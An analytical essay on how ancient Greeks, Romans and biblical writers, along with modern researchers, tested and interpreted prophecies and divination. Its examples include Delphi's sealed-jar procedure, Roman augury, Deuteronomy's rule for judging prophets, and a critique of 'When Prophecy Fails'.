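When Xerxes of Persia was preparing to invade Greece in 480 BCE, the Athenians asked Delphi what to do. The fullest account is in *The History of Herodotus*, translated by G. C. Macaulay. The envoys had just sat down when the Pythia told them to flee to the ends of the earth, because fire and war would destroy their city. Timon, a prominent Delphian, advised the horrified envoys to go back carrying branches, as people did when begging for mercy. They asked for a better oracle and said they would stay in the temple until they died if they didn't get one.

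The second reply was milder. The oracle said that everything else in Attica, the Athenians' territory, would fall, but Zeus would grant them a "bulwark of wood", usually translated as a wooden wall, that would save them and their children. It told them to retreat from the invading army, though they would face it one day. It ended by predicting that "divine" Salamis, an island near Athens, would destroy "sons of women".

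The second request was worthless as a cross-check because the envoys gave the Pythia no new facts and told her what sort of answer they wanted. Véliz, in Literary Hub, mentions ancient spells for magicians who found a first prophecy too grim and wanted a better one. The envoys used persuasion for the same purpose.

The public debate in Athens was a more useful check. Some older men thought the wooden wall meant the Acropolis, the city's citadel, which once had a thorn hedge around it. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the lines about Salamis troubled them. The professional interpreters said these lines foretold an Athenian defeat at sea. They advised the Athenians to leave Attica without fighting and settle somewhere else.

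Themistocles, a rising politician, replied that the god would have called Salamis "merciless" if Athenians were going to die there. The god had called it "divine", so Themistocles argued that the dead must be the enemy's. The assembly preferred this reading and decided to fight the Persians at sea. The Greek fleet won at Salamis later that year.

An adjective is weak evidence about a naval battle, but the interpreters' case rested on the same two lines and was no stronger. The Athenians also had good reasons, independent of the verses, to prefer Themistocles' plan. A few years earlier he had persuaded them to spend the silver from their mines on 200 warships for a war with the nearby island of Aegina, so they already had a large fleet. The interpreters' knowledge of oracles gave them no special insight into whether that fleet could win. In Athens they could advise, but the citizens made the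 decision and could take someone else's advice.

The debate tested which reading made better sense of the verses and which plan was more practical, but not whether the Pythia knew anything. If the Athenians had fought and lost, people would have said that the interpreters were right and that Delphi had foretold the defeat.

Herodotus wrote about fifty years after these events, when some Athenians could still remember them, so the consultation and the debate probably happened in some form. The mention of Salamis is more suspicious, because somebody could have added it after the battle became famous. But we might expect a forger who knew the outcome to have promised a victory more clearly.

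In the same crisis, the city of Argos asked Delphi how to act, and the Pythia told it to stay on guard with its spear drawn in. The Argives told Herodotus they took this as forbidding an alliance against Persia. Even so, their council offered to join if Sparta agreed to a thirty-year peace and gave Argos half the command. The Spartans would not share the command equally, and Argos stayed out of the war. Other Greeks said the Argives had made the demand because they knew Sparta would refuse. If so, the council had already decided to stay neutral, and the oracle gave it a respectable excuse.

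### Asking Apollo about his father

In 388 BCE another Spartan king, Agesipolis, was about to invade Argos. The Argives used to hold off invaders by announcing a holy truce, and he suspected them of moving their sacred months to suit the emergency. Xenophon, who lived at the time, writes in his *Hellenica* (printed in the first volumes of *Xenophon in Seven Volumes*) that Agesipolis went to the oracle of Zeus at Olympia and asked whether he could piously ignore a truce that the Argives claimed only when an army was coming. Zeus said yes. Agesipolis then went straight to Delphi and asked Apollo whether he agreed with his father, Zeus, and Apollo said he did.

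Agesipolis's appeal to a second oracle lost most of its value because he told Delphi the first answer and framed the question so that Apollo could disagree only by contradicting his father Zeus, the king of the gods. He had also argued his own side at Olympia, where no Argive was present to reply. It would have been fairer to send different envoys to Delphi with a neutral question about the truce, before anyone there knew what Zeus had said.

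Scholars disagree about his motives. Some see a cynical trick, but the historian Hugh Bowden thinks this doesn't fit Xenophon's portrayal of him. Eidinow quotes Michael Flower's view that a Greek could arrange a consultation to get the result he wanted and still believe in it. She adds that the support of two gods would have made people less likely to suspect bribery, and that a general needed people to see that he was doing the right thing.

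Agesipolis's behaviour during the campaign fits Flower's view. On the first evening an earthquake struck, and the soldiers expected to go home, as an earlier Spartan army had done. Agesipolis said that an earthquake before the invasion would have been a warning, but that one after it had begun was encouragement. Later, after lightning had killed some of his men, he sacrificed animals before fortifying a post, and their livers lacked a lobe. This time he took his army home. By then he had done the Argives a great deal of damage, so he gave up less by obeying the sign than he would have at the start.

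The account of the campaign is reliable, but the story of the clever question is less certain because Greek writers attributed it to more than one person. Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, says the Spartan king Agesilaus asked it before an expedition to Asia, and most manuscripts of Aristotle's *Rhetoric* attribute it to Hegesippus. Xenophon's version is the most likely to be right because it is the earliest.

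### The gold jar and the silver jar

The Athenians used a much better procedure in 352/1 BCE (their year ran from summer to summer). They were arguing with neighbouring Megara over land sacred to Demeter and her daughter Kore, the goddesses of the sanctuary at Eleusis. They also had to decide whether to lease out some land that people were already farming, which would pay for a portico and repairs at the sanctuary, or leave it fallow out of respect for the goddesses.

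The Athenians carved their decision on stone, and much of it survives. De Martinis (2017), in *Decreto concernente la terra sacra del santuario di Eleusi*, prints the Greek text, which sets out these steps:

1. The council's secretary wrote the two options on two matching pieces of tin, one for leasing the land and one for leaving it fallow.
2. In front of the assembly, the chairman rolled up each piece, wrapped it in wool and put it in a bronze jar.
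3. He shook the jar and drew the pieces out one at a time. The first went into a gold jar and the second into a silver one.
4. Another chairman closed both jars with the public seal, and any citizen who wished could add his own. Officials then took the jars up to the Acropolis.
5. The assembly elected three envoys, who went to Delphi and asked whether the Athenians should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one.
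6. When the envoys came back, officials brought the jars down and had the god's answer and the writing on the tin read out to the assembly. The city was to do whatever the chosen piece said.

Nobody in Athens or Delphi knew which option was in which jar. A man who wanted to farm the land could bribe the Pythia to say "gold", but he would have an even chance of getting the opposite of what he wanted. The Pythia couldn't please the Athenians by guessing which option most of them preferred. The envoys could lie about her answer, but they wouldn't know which option the lie would favor.

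The Athenians protected the jars too. Alexander of Abonoteichus could open his clients' sealed questions because they handed them over to him, but the Athenians kept theirs in Athens. A citizen who distrusted the officials could add his own seal and check it later. Reading out both pieces would also have exposed a secretary who had written the same option twice. A dishonest chairman might still have marked a piece and recognised it by touch, but he had to draw it in front of the assembly and would also have needed an accomplice at Delphi.

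None of this made the answer more likely to be right. Suppose the Pythia had no special knowledge and said "gold" 80% of the time. The lease was equally likely to be in either jar, so the chance that she would choose it was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The result is the same whatever her preference for gold. Like the Zande rule of testing two fowls, the procedure removed bias but left the result to chance. It also gave her only two options, both written by Athenians, so she couldn't tell them to lease half the land or to let Megara have it.

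According to the Athenian historian Philochorus, the god said it was better to leave the land unworked. Nobody could check this answer, because nobody could know what the goddesses would have done if Athens had leased the land. But the Athenians could have used the same jars to test Delphi. They could have put a true statement in one jar and a false statement in the other, then asked which jar held the true one. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such questions right. No record exists of any Greek city trying this.

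### How ambiguous were Delphi's replies?

"Gold" has only one meaning, so the assembly had nothing to interpret. The wooden wall reply left the main decision to the Athenians. If the Pythia knew nothing about the war, this vagueness probably helped, because it let them use what they knew about ships. A plain order to emigrate would have been harder to argue with. But if she had known how the battle would end, vagueness would have been dangerous, since the assembly might easily have followed the interpreters. Her accuracy would also have been harder to judge, because nobody can score a forecast that fits both a victory and a defeat.

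Scholars disagree about how many of Delphi's famous double-meaning replies the Pythia really gave. Fontenrose made the strongest case for doubt in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978). He sorted the surviving replies by how soon after the consultation they were recorded, and classed about 75 as historical because the evidence for them was early enough. Most of these were plain instructions or approvals, often about worship, and hardly any were predictions or riddles. He counted the sealed-jar consultation as historical but the wooden wall reply as doubtful.

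Inscriptions support him. *State and Religion in Athenian Inscriptions* describes a fifth-century Athenian decree about offerings of barley and wheat at Eleusis. The decree cites "the oracle from Delphi" and then specifies what share of the harvest farmers should give and who should collect it, which suggests that the Athenians didn't treat the oracle as a riddle. Eidinow finds that people who went back with a second question usually wanted practical details, such as where to find a hero's bones.

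Many of the famous riddles also have suspiciously neat endings. According to Herodotus, the Spartans asked about conquering Arcadia, the region to their north, and the Pythia promised them the Arcadian city of Tegea to dance on and its plain to measure with a rope. They marched there carrying chains for their future slaves and lost the battle. The Tegeans put the prisoners in those chains and made them measure out the plain as farm labourers. Storytellers may have turned a plainer reply into this riddle, or there may never have been a reply.

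But Fontenrose's evidence is also selective. Cities carved replies on stone to show that a god had approved something, and they had little reason to carve one that had confused them. Around 500 BCE, the philosopher Heraclitus wrote that the god at Delphi neither speaks plainly nor hides his meaning but gives a sign. That was before the wooden wall debate and decades before Herodotus, so Delphi's reputation for indirectness can't have been purely Herodotus's invention. Lisa Maurizio, another classicist, has argued that Greeks reshaped replies as they passed them on by word of mouth, so searching for the Pythia's original words is largely futile.

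Scholars also use "ambiguous" in different ways. Eidinow notes that Pierre Bonnechere's list of ambiguous replies includes the wooden wall and a clear order that shocked the people who received it. Yet Bonnechere counts a riddle about the bones of the hero Orestes as unambiguous. A list of only the replies that could support opposite decisions would be much shorter.

Fontenrose is probably right that in ordinary consultations, people who asked whether it would be better to do something usually got a yes, a no or the name of a god to sacrifice to. Replies about wars could have been different, because a plain prediction might soon prove wrong. Few of those replies survive in records made at the time.

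## Rome: who interpreted signs and who decided

In Athens, the citizens' assembly decided what an oracle's reply meant, but in the Roman Republic (about 509 to 27 BCE) this was usually up to the Senate, a council of several hundred men, most of whom had held public office. The Senate consulted several groups of religious experts, who could only advise it. Roman officials mostly wanted to know whether the gods were angry, how to calm them, and whether to go ahead with a vote or a battle that day, and they seldom asked what was going to happen.

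### From a strange birth to a decree

A prodigy was a strange event that Romans took as a sign of the gods' anger. A list of prodigies by the Roman writer Julius Obsequens, which Attalus publishes in English, includes a boy born with four hands and four feet, and a torch seen in the night sky. People reported such events to a magistrate. One of the two consuls, the chief magistrates elected each year, then put the reports to the Senate. In 217 BCE, when the reports included two shields that had sweated blood, the consul brought the witnesses into the chamber.

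The Senate first decided whether a prodigy concerned the state. In 169 BCE a man reported that a palm tree had sprung up in his courtyard, and the Senate dismissed the report because the courtyard was private property. It also dismissed a report from Fregellae of a spear that had burned for two hours without being consumed, because the town was not Roman territory. Senators had good reason to be strict, since every prodigy they accepted alarmed the public.

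If the Senate accepted a prodigy, it chose which experts to ask. It could consult the pontiffs, priests who supervised public ritual, or the haruspices, specialists from Etruria, north of Rome, who interpreted entrails, lightning and prodigies. For the most frightening cases it turned to the keepers of the Sibylline Books, Greek verses that Romans attributed to a prophetess called the Sibyl. The experts recommended rites, the Senate decided which to hold, and the magistrates carried them out. The historian Livy usually places this process at the start of the consuls' year, but Satterfield notes that many scholars doubt it always happened then.

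The Sibylline Books had two keepers at first, then ten and eventually fifteen, who could open them only when the Senate told them to. O'Brien and Vervaet (2020) cite the historian A. Gillmeister, who regards the keepers as a religious commission of the Senate with no permanent mandate. According to YourDictionary's *Sibylline books*, the keepers looked for rites that would avert a disaster, not for exact predictions, and the public heard only their interpretation, not the verses.

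This procedure made it hard for one frightened or ambitious diviner to set policy, because he had to convince the Senate. But senators checked only whether the shields had really sweated and whose land the tree was on, not whether defeats were more common after shields sweated.

Officially approved advice could still be cruel. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BCE, the Senate had the keepers consult the Books. The Romans then buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive, according to TheCollector's *How the Sibylline Books Guided Ancient Rome Through Total Disaster*. Outsiders could not read the verses, so they had no way to argue that the keepers had misread them.

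### Augurs and the power to stop a vote

The augurs were a college of priests who specialised in the auspices, signs by which Jupiter was supposed to permit or forbid an action. An auspice applied to a particular act on a particular day, unlike a prodigy, which could appear anywhere and led to rites. The magistrate in charge took the auspices himself, and the augurs ruled on whether he had done it properly. Cicero, in *On Divination* (translated in 1923), says that after Rome expelled its kings, Romans did no public business, at home or abroad, without first taking the auspices.

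By Cicero's time, in the first century BCE, Roman magistrates commonly sought Jupiter's approval by offering food to caged chickens. If the birds ate so greedily that crumbs fell from their beaks, they took it as a sign that Jupiter approved. Cicero complained that the birds were starving and that the magistrate's assistant reported good signs without looking up. Starving chickens nearly always eat, so the magistrate learned almost nothing from the result.

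A fault in the auspices could be a bad sign or a human mistake, and it could invalidate public business long afterwards. In the Perseids edition of Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, the Romans blame a flawed election for the neglect of some ceremonies. The Senate makes the magistrates resign and has the auspices taken again.

A rule like this gives a lot of power to whoever decides when to look for mistakes. Suppose an election involved 50 ritual steps and officials got each one slightly wrong 2% of the time. About 64% of elections would then contain at least one fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An opponent who searched only the records of elections he disliked could overturn most of them without inventing a fault.

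Magistrates could also block a vote in advance by "watching the sky" for lightning, which was a good sign for most purposes but a bad one for elections. In November 57 BCE the tribune Milo did this to delay an election in which his enemy Clodius was a candidate. Milo was trying to prosecute Clodius for violence, and winning office would have made Clodius immune. The consul Metellus Nepos, a relative of Clodius, wanted the vote to go ahead. He told Milo to deliver his announcement in the Forum, then hurried towards the voting ground to avoid hearing it. Milo caught up with him and announced the bad sign, and Nepos gave up. The election took place in January, and Clodius won.

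Scholars disagree about what stopped the vote. In *Roman Republican Augury* (2019), the historian Lindsay Driediger-Murphy argues that watching the sky was legally enough, because the magistrate had asked Jupiter a question and was waiting for the answer. In a 2020 review of the book, Berthelet objects that Milo had already put up a notice saying he would watch the sky on every election day, yet he still had to chase the consul. This seems a good objection, because neither man would have needed to run if the notice had been enough.

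Obstruction worked only if the other side respected it. In 59 BCE the consul Bibulus stayed at home and announced that he was watching the sky for omens, but his colleague Julius Caesar passed his laws anyway. Caesar's enemies said for years that these laws were invalid, but the laws remained in force.

### Did unwelcome signs bind the powerful?

Many modern scholars have treated Roman divination mainly as a tool of the elite, which senators used to calm the public, discipline ambitious colleagues and gain time. Plenty of evidence supports this view. O'Brien and Vervaet mention work by M. Monaca on consuls and emperors who used the Sibylline Books for personal gain. In 54 BCE, according to Cicero, candidates for the consulship had arranged for three augurs to testify that a law had been passed when it had not.

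Two years earlier, senators were arguing about who should restore an exiled king of Egypt, a lucrative job that Pompey's friends wanted for him. The keepers then found Sibylline verses against helping an Egyptian king with a large force. Cicero wrote in a letter that the Senate supported this objection out of malice rather than piety.

Driediger-Murphy (2011), in *Human Will and Divine Will in Roman Divination*, argues that convenient signs can't show whether Romans believed in them. A senator who welcomed a bad omen may have faked it, or he may have believed in it and been pleased. Cases in which people obeyed a sign that hurt them are more informative, so she collects those. In 168 BCE, the consul Crassus made a mistake with the auspices when he set the date for his troops to assemble. His Roman legions had to stay behind, and he spent the year in obscurity while his colleague conquered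 Macedonia. In 212 BCE, during the war against Hannibal, prodigies kept both consuls and all the praetors, the next most senior magistrates, in Rome until late April.

Her best case began in 163 BCE, when the consul Tiberius Sempronius Gracchus was presiding over the election of his successors. The official reporting the first group's votes suddenly died. The public was uneasy, so Gracchus took the matter to the Senate, which consulted the haruspices. They said that the president of the election had not been qualified to hold it. Gracchus, who was also an augur, angrily rejected this, and the new consuls took office.

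Some months later, Gracchus wrote to the augurs from his province of Sardinia. While reading books on augury, he had remembered making a mistake with the tent from which he took the auspices. The augurs ruled that the election was faulty, and both consuls resigned.

Some scholars suspect that Gracchus wanted to keep a new commander out of Corsica, next to Sardinia, so that he could act more freely. Driediger-Murphy replies that the Senate had probably assigned the two islands separately, that there is no good evidence of a feud, and that the Senate eventually recalled Gracchus too. He also had to admit that the haruspices, whom he had publicly rebuffed, had been right. She is probably correct that he was sincere. The consuls' resignation is weaker evidence of piety, because they could hardly have stayed in office after the augurs had ruled against them.

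The haruspices and the augurs eventually agreed, but this was not a good cross-check. Gracchus was conscientious and had the rulebook to consult, so once the haruspices had told him he had done something wrong, he was likely to find a mistake.

In a chapter of the volume by Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow, Driediger-Murphy points out that the phrase *usque ad litationem* ("until the sacrifice is accepted") occurs only once in Latin literature. Historians have cited it for the common assumption that a Roman magistrate who found bad entrails simply killed more animals until they were good. In 176 BCE the consul Petilius sacrificed an ox whose liver lacked a "head", a very bad sign. He reported this to the Senate, which told him to try again. He later reported that three oxen had failed. Meanwhile the other consul said that his ox's liver had dissolved in the cooking pot. Only then did the Senate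 order the sacrifices to continue until the gods accepted them. Most of the gods eventually did, but Salus, the goddess of safety, reportedly never accepted Petilius's offering.

This suggests that a consul could not keep sacrificing on his own authority until he got the answer he wanted. But the Senate could tell him to, and repeating sacrifices until one is favourable has the same weakness as the Yi practice of burning bones until the cracks are favourable. The consuls still drew lots for their provinces despite the refusal by Salus.

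Driediger-Murphy's cases show that unwelcome signs sometimes constrained powerful men, but not how often. Even if politicians had faked nine out of ten signs, the remaining ones would still have provided her with examples. Roman writers also admired men who obeyed signs against their own interests, so they were more likely to preserve those stories. She acknowledges that motives are hard to know and that counting the surviving cases would not produce meaningful statistics.

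She is too confident that Metellus Nepos must have obeyed Milo for religious reasons. He may have feared that the augurs would annul the election later. Berthelet adds that scholars long ago stopped seeing Roman aristocrats as purely cynical, so the two sides are closer than her book makes them seem. They are also compatible, because faking a veto is worthwhile only if people usually obey vetoes. Milo probably exploited the rule, and this worked because Nepos, whatever his reason, didn't feel free to ignore it.

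### Cicero's case against prediction

Cicero was an augur when he wrote *On Divination*, an imaginary debate that Harland, in *Assyrians, Chaldeans, Egyptians, Celts, and others*, dates to about 44 BCE. His brother Quintus defends diviners in the first book by pointing to their results, and Cicero attacks divination in the second.

Cicero begins by asking what a diviner could be an expert in. A doctor is better than a diviner at predicting the course of an illness, a ship's pilot at predicting a storm, and a general at predicting an ambush. Quintus had put such cases aside and defined divination as foreseeing things that happen by chance. Cicero replies that a chance event has no cause that could reveal it beforehand, so not even a god could foresee it. But if fate has fixed everything, he argues, nothing happens by chance and a warning can't help anyone escape.

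This argument rules out certainty about chance events, but not useful probabilities. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, but an insurer can estimate the odds well enough to set a price. The comparison with the doctor and the pilot is more damaging, because it requires a diviner to do better than the best expert available, not just to be right sometimes.

Cicero's strongest argument against divination is about how often prophecies fail. The philosopher Cratippus had said that one prophecy too accurate to be luck would prove that divination exists, just as seeing clearly once proves that a person has sight. He added that many prophecies come true. Cicero answers that many more fail, and that someone who shoots at a target all day will occasionally hit it. Every kind of diviner could produce at least one success, including the kinds that Cratippus rejected. Cicero gives no tally,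 so we can't check whether failures outnumbered successes.

He does mention one run of failures that he and Quintus had witnessed. During the civil war of 49 to 48 BCE, soothsayers in Rome sent encouraging messages to Pompey's side, but the opposite of what they predicted nearly always happened, and Pompey lost. If the predictions had been reliably wrong, he could have used them by assuming the opposite. More likely, the soothsayers kept predicting victory because he wanted to hear it.

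Cicero also finds the signs inconsistent. A liver without a head was the worst possible sign, yet the next animal sacrificed was often perfectly favourable, and he asks what had become of the first warning. Romans thought thunder on the left was lucky, while Greeks preferred it on the right. When Cicero compared rules with Deiotarus, a king in Asia Minor who never travelled without consulting birds, some were exact opposites. At most one of the two systems could be right, and neither man had a test to show which.

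Cicero thought the author of the Sibylline verses was clever to leave out names and dates, because whatever happened would then seem to have been foretold. The first letters of the lines also spelled out words, which suggested to him a careful writer rather than a frenzied prophetess.

Yet Cicero wanted to keep the augurs, their rules and their authority. He says that two consuls who had put to sea against the auspices two centuries earlier deserved to die, although he didn't believe the chickens could predict a naval battle. These views are compatible, just as someone can think that an oath has no supernatural force and still want courts to punish perjury. Cicero thought that augural law had begun as a belief in prediction and survived because it was politically useful. For instance, the rule against voting during thunder gave Rome's leaders an excuse to postpone an election and let them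 judge whether it was valid.

Cicero says his fellow augur Gaius Marcellus took this political view, while another augur, Appius Claudius, believed that augury really did reveal the future. Cicero himself had defended divination in an earlier work, *On the Laws*, so scholars disagree about how far the speaker in the second book of *On Divination* expresses Cicero's own opinion.

The defence works only if leading men use their power to postpone elections for the state's benefit, and Milo used it against an enemy. It also depends on other people taking the signs more seriously than Cicero did. He told Quintus that they could discuss the truth of soothsaying freely because they were alone, but he then published the conversation.

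### Who was allowed to ask

Cicero wanted the Sibylline Books kept locked up. Early in 44 BCE, a false rumour had spread that one of their keepers was about to tell the Senate that Caesar must be called king for Rome's safety. The rumour showed how useful the Books could be to a ruler, and Cicero urged the priests to report anything from them except a call for a king.

The Senate had been trying to control private prophecy for much longer. In 213 BCE, with Hannibal still in Italy, it had a magistrate order people to hand in any books of prophecies they owned. Some contained verses by a seer named Marcius. One prophecy seemed to describe the disaster at Cannae, but it became public only after the battle. Romans were still impressed, so they took seriously a second prophecy with instructions to hold games for Apollo. Before acting on it, the Senate had the keepers look in the Sibylline Books.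 This check was sensible but weak, because the keepers already knew what they were supposed to confirm.

Augustus, the first emperor, went much further. His biographer Suetonius writes that he collected and burned more than 2,000 prophetic writings after becoming chief pontiff in 12 BCE. He kept only some of the Sibylline Books, which he put in the temple of Apollo next to his house. The historian Cassius Dio writes that in 11 CE Augustus forbade diviners to see a client alone or to predict anyone's death, even in front of witnesses. Conspirators can use a prediction that the ruler will die soon to decide when to act, and the prediction may then help to bring about his death. The Bamoun kingdom's ban on asking spiders about the chief's health had a similar purpose.

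Under both the Republic and the emperors, giving interpretation to an official body took the decision away from the diviner. Under the Republic, no one person had a monopoly on interpretation, because the senators, priests and magistrates involved were often rivals. When the keepers found the verses about Egypt in 56 BCE, a tribune named Gaius Cato feared that the Senate would suppress them, so he made the keepers read them to the people. Augustus, by contrast, belonged to all the major colleges of priests and dominated the Senate. After he burned the private collections, hardly anyone could compare the official verses with another copy.

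## What happened when predictions failed

Augustus burned prophecies that might have caused trouble, so nobody could later check which had been wrong. A rule in the Hebrew Bible, by contrast, lets listeners judge a prophet by whether a prediction comes true.

### The test in Deuteronomy

In chapter 18 of Deuteronomy, Moses promises the Israelites that God will send them prophets, and tells them to listen. A prophet who makes up a message in God's name, or speaks for other gods, must die. To recognise a made-up message, people should wait to see whether it comes true. If it does not, God did not send it.

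*The Jewish Study Bible on Deuteronomy 18:20-23* (Scriptural Mormonism, 2026) quotes a commentary that describes the rule as an attempt to choose between prophets who all claimed to speak for God but contradicted one another. One of the commentary's examples comes from the First Book of Kings. About 400 prophets told King Ahab of Israel to attack the town of Ramoth-gilead, while a single prophet, Micaiah, predicted disaster. Ahab ordered Micaiah jailed until Ahab came home safely. Micaiah accepted this test, saying that if Ahab did return safely, God had not spoken through him. Ahab died in the battle.

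The test showed clearly who was right, but Ahab needed to know before the battle. Knowing how often each prophet had been right could have helped him earlier, but all he seems to have remembered about Micaiah was that his prophecies were never favourable.

Deuteronomy's rule also rejects a message after a single failure. This suits a prophet who claims to speak for an infallible god, but it would be a bad way to judge an ordinary forecaster. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts, each with a 90% chance of being right, will get at least one wrong about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

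A death penalty for false prophecy also gives prophets a reason to avoid predictions that people can check. The biblical scholar Eugene Merrill, quoted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Eugene H. Merrill on Deuteronomy 18:22* (2026), points out that a false prophet could escape punishment by predicting events long after his own death. Merrill thinks people would have distrusted a prophet who never spoke about the near future. A prophet could also be vague, as Delphi was in telling Croesus that he would destroy a great empire without saying which one. Bratcher, in *Criteria of False Prophets*, argues that an exact match between prediction and event shouldn't be the only test of a prophet. He may be right about what the passage meant, but listeners who accept a looser match will catch fewer false prophets.

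People don't seem to have applied the rule strictly. Scriptural Mormonism's *K.L. Noll on Unfulfilled Prophecies from Biblical Prophets* (2021) reproduces a passage in which the historian K. L. Noll gives examples of failed prophecies from inside and outside the Bible. A prophet at Mari, in Mesopotamia, announced that the god Dagan would hand the king of Babylon over to Mari's king, but Babylon won. Jeremiah predicted that Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon would successfully invade Egypt, which Noll also counts as a failure. Jeremiah still became one of the most revered prophets in the Bible.

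Chapter 13 of Deuteronomy also forbids the Israelites to listen to a prophet who urges them to follow other gods, even if a sign he offered has come true (*Deuteronomy 13:1–3; Jeremiah 28:9*). This is a sensible restriction on deference, whatever one thinks of the religious rule. A man who correctly predicts a battle has given people some reason to believe his next military forecast, but no reason to let him decide what they should worship.

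### Prophets who promise good news

The Book of Jeremiah sets a higher standard of proof for prophets who promise peace. In about 594 BCE, Babylon dominated the kingdom of Judah and had carried off its former king, Jeconiah, along with vessels from the temple in Jerusalem. A prophet named Hananiah announced in the temple that God would break Babylon's power and bring back the king and the vessels within two years. Jeremiah, who had been urging people to submit to Babylon, answered "Amen" and said he hoped it would happen. But he added that earlier prophets had foretold war, disaster and pestilence, and that if a prophet foretold good fortune, people could know God had sent him only after his words came true (translation from Posen Library's *A Contest between True and False Prophets*).

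Jeremiah appealed to precedent, but there is also a statistical reason to be more skeptical of welcome predictions. Suppose war and peace are equally likely, and that half of all prophets are honest and right 80% of the time, while the other half always promise peace to please the king. A prediction of war will then be right 80% of the time, but a promise of peace will be right only 60% of the time, because most of the prophets who promise peace would do so whatever they expected to happen.

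Hananiah's promise had a two-year deadline, so people could tell when it had failed. The deadline passed before Judah rebelled against Babylon again and the Babylonians destroyed Jerusalem in about 587 BCE. Anyone who remembered the promise therefore had time to become more sceptical of similar ones.

Predictions of disaster were much harder to test. According to the *Biblical Parallels Index*, other passages in Jeremiah and Ezekiel suggest that people can avert a divine decree by repenting, so even a true prophet's warning may not come true. The prophet Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented, God forgave them and the city survived. An article in NewsDay draws on Jeremiah to argue that Jonah can still count as a true prophet under Deuteronomy's rule, because the purpose of a warning, unlike that of a promise, is to make people change.

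Warnings can prevent what they predict. If an engineer says that a dam will burst and the owners repair it, nobody should call her a bad forecaster when it holds. But a prophet who only ever predicts disaster can use this excuse every time, by saying that the people repented whenever the disaster doesn't come.

The remedy is for the predictor to state the condition beforehand and for someone else to decide whether people have met it. Jonah's words to Nineveh contain no condition. If he had told Nineveh and twenty other cities that each would fall unless its people repented, listeners could have ignored the cities that repented and counted how many of the rest fell.

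### Alexander's improved answers

Alexander of Abonoteichus, who ran the snake oracle on the Black Sea, dealt with failure by rewriting his records. Lucian gives an example in *Alexander the False Prophet*. In about 161 CE, a Roman governor named Severianus asked the oracle about invading Armenia. Alexander sent him a verse that promised victory and a triumphant return to Rome. Severianus invaded, and the Parthians destroyed his army. Alexander then replaced the verse in his records with one that warned against the expedition.

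Alexander handled other failures differently. If he had promised a sick person recovery and the patient died, he produced a second verse saying there was no hope. During a war on the Danube, he told the Romans to throw two lions into the river and promised a great victory. The lions swam across, the enemy clubbed them to death, and the Romans suffered a terrible defeat. Alexander borrowed Delphi's old defence, that the god had foretold a victory without saying whose.

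Some clients made excuses for Alexander. A Roman senator named Rutilianus asked who should teach his son, and Alexander named Pythagoras and Homer, both long dead. When the boy died a few days later, Alexander had nothing to say. Rutilianus said the oracle had predicted the death by naming only dead teachers.

Secondary elaborations like these do less damage than a changed record. Rutilianus did not hide what the oracle had said, so anyone who heard him could still decide that it had failed. But anyone who consulted Alexander's records after the Armenian disaster would have found only an accurate warning.

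Lucian hated Alexander and claimed that Alexander had tried to have him murdered, so he may have exaggerated or invented some of these stories. Other ancient writers mention Severianus's defeat, but we have only Lucian's word for the substituted verse. If the verse was replaced, a copy kept outside the shrine would have revealed the change. As the client, Severianus had the best reason to keep a copy, but he was dead by then.

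### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Martin could not quietly replace her prediction, because magazines and newspapers had published it.

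Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. They expected that people who had committed themselves deeply to a belief, and had fellow believers to support them, would keep it after events had disproved it and would try harder to convert others.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that Martin's followers became more eager for publicity after her prophecy failed. No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted the press themselves. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and change some of them to relieve the discomfort.

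In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, including a recently unsealed box. He concludes that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this.

The psychologists needed to show that the group had made little effort to convert people before the prophecy failed. They wrote that none of more than 50 editors and publishers seemed to have printed Charles Laughead's announcement of the flood. But Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Martin and the Laugheads were also planning a book of her teachings. In May, one of Martin's extraterrestrials had told her to "spread the news, tell the story". The researchers' own notes describe the group's "real proselytizing" of five teenage boys.

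Kelly also found that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The authors counted this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the authors used this to illustrate the group's proselytising technique.

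The observers' influence on the group was a more serious problem. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied passionately that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. The book's best evidence that faith survives failure was therefore partly a response to one of its authors.

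Other observers strengthened the group's beliefs before the deadline. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the arrival of Williams and a colleague as independent confirmation. Kelly names eight researchers and observers. According to the book, only eight of the 33 people who attended the Michigan meetings were heavily committed.

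Kelly is convincing about the recruiting and the interference. Some of the recruiting he cites dates from 18 and 19 December, after an earlier promised rescue had failed, so the psychologists could call it a reaction to disappointment. That explanation doesn't fit the magazine announcements or the messages from the spring.

Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is weaker. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that their spirits may have been lifted. These sound more like reinterpretations than admissions of error. All three went on believing in messages from space. But the group broke up, and Kelly found no trace of the flood prophecy or the message cancelling it in 24 later volumes of Martin's teachings. That is hard to reconcile with the book's account of unshaken faith in the prophecy.

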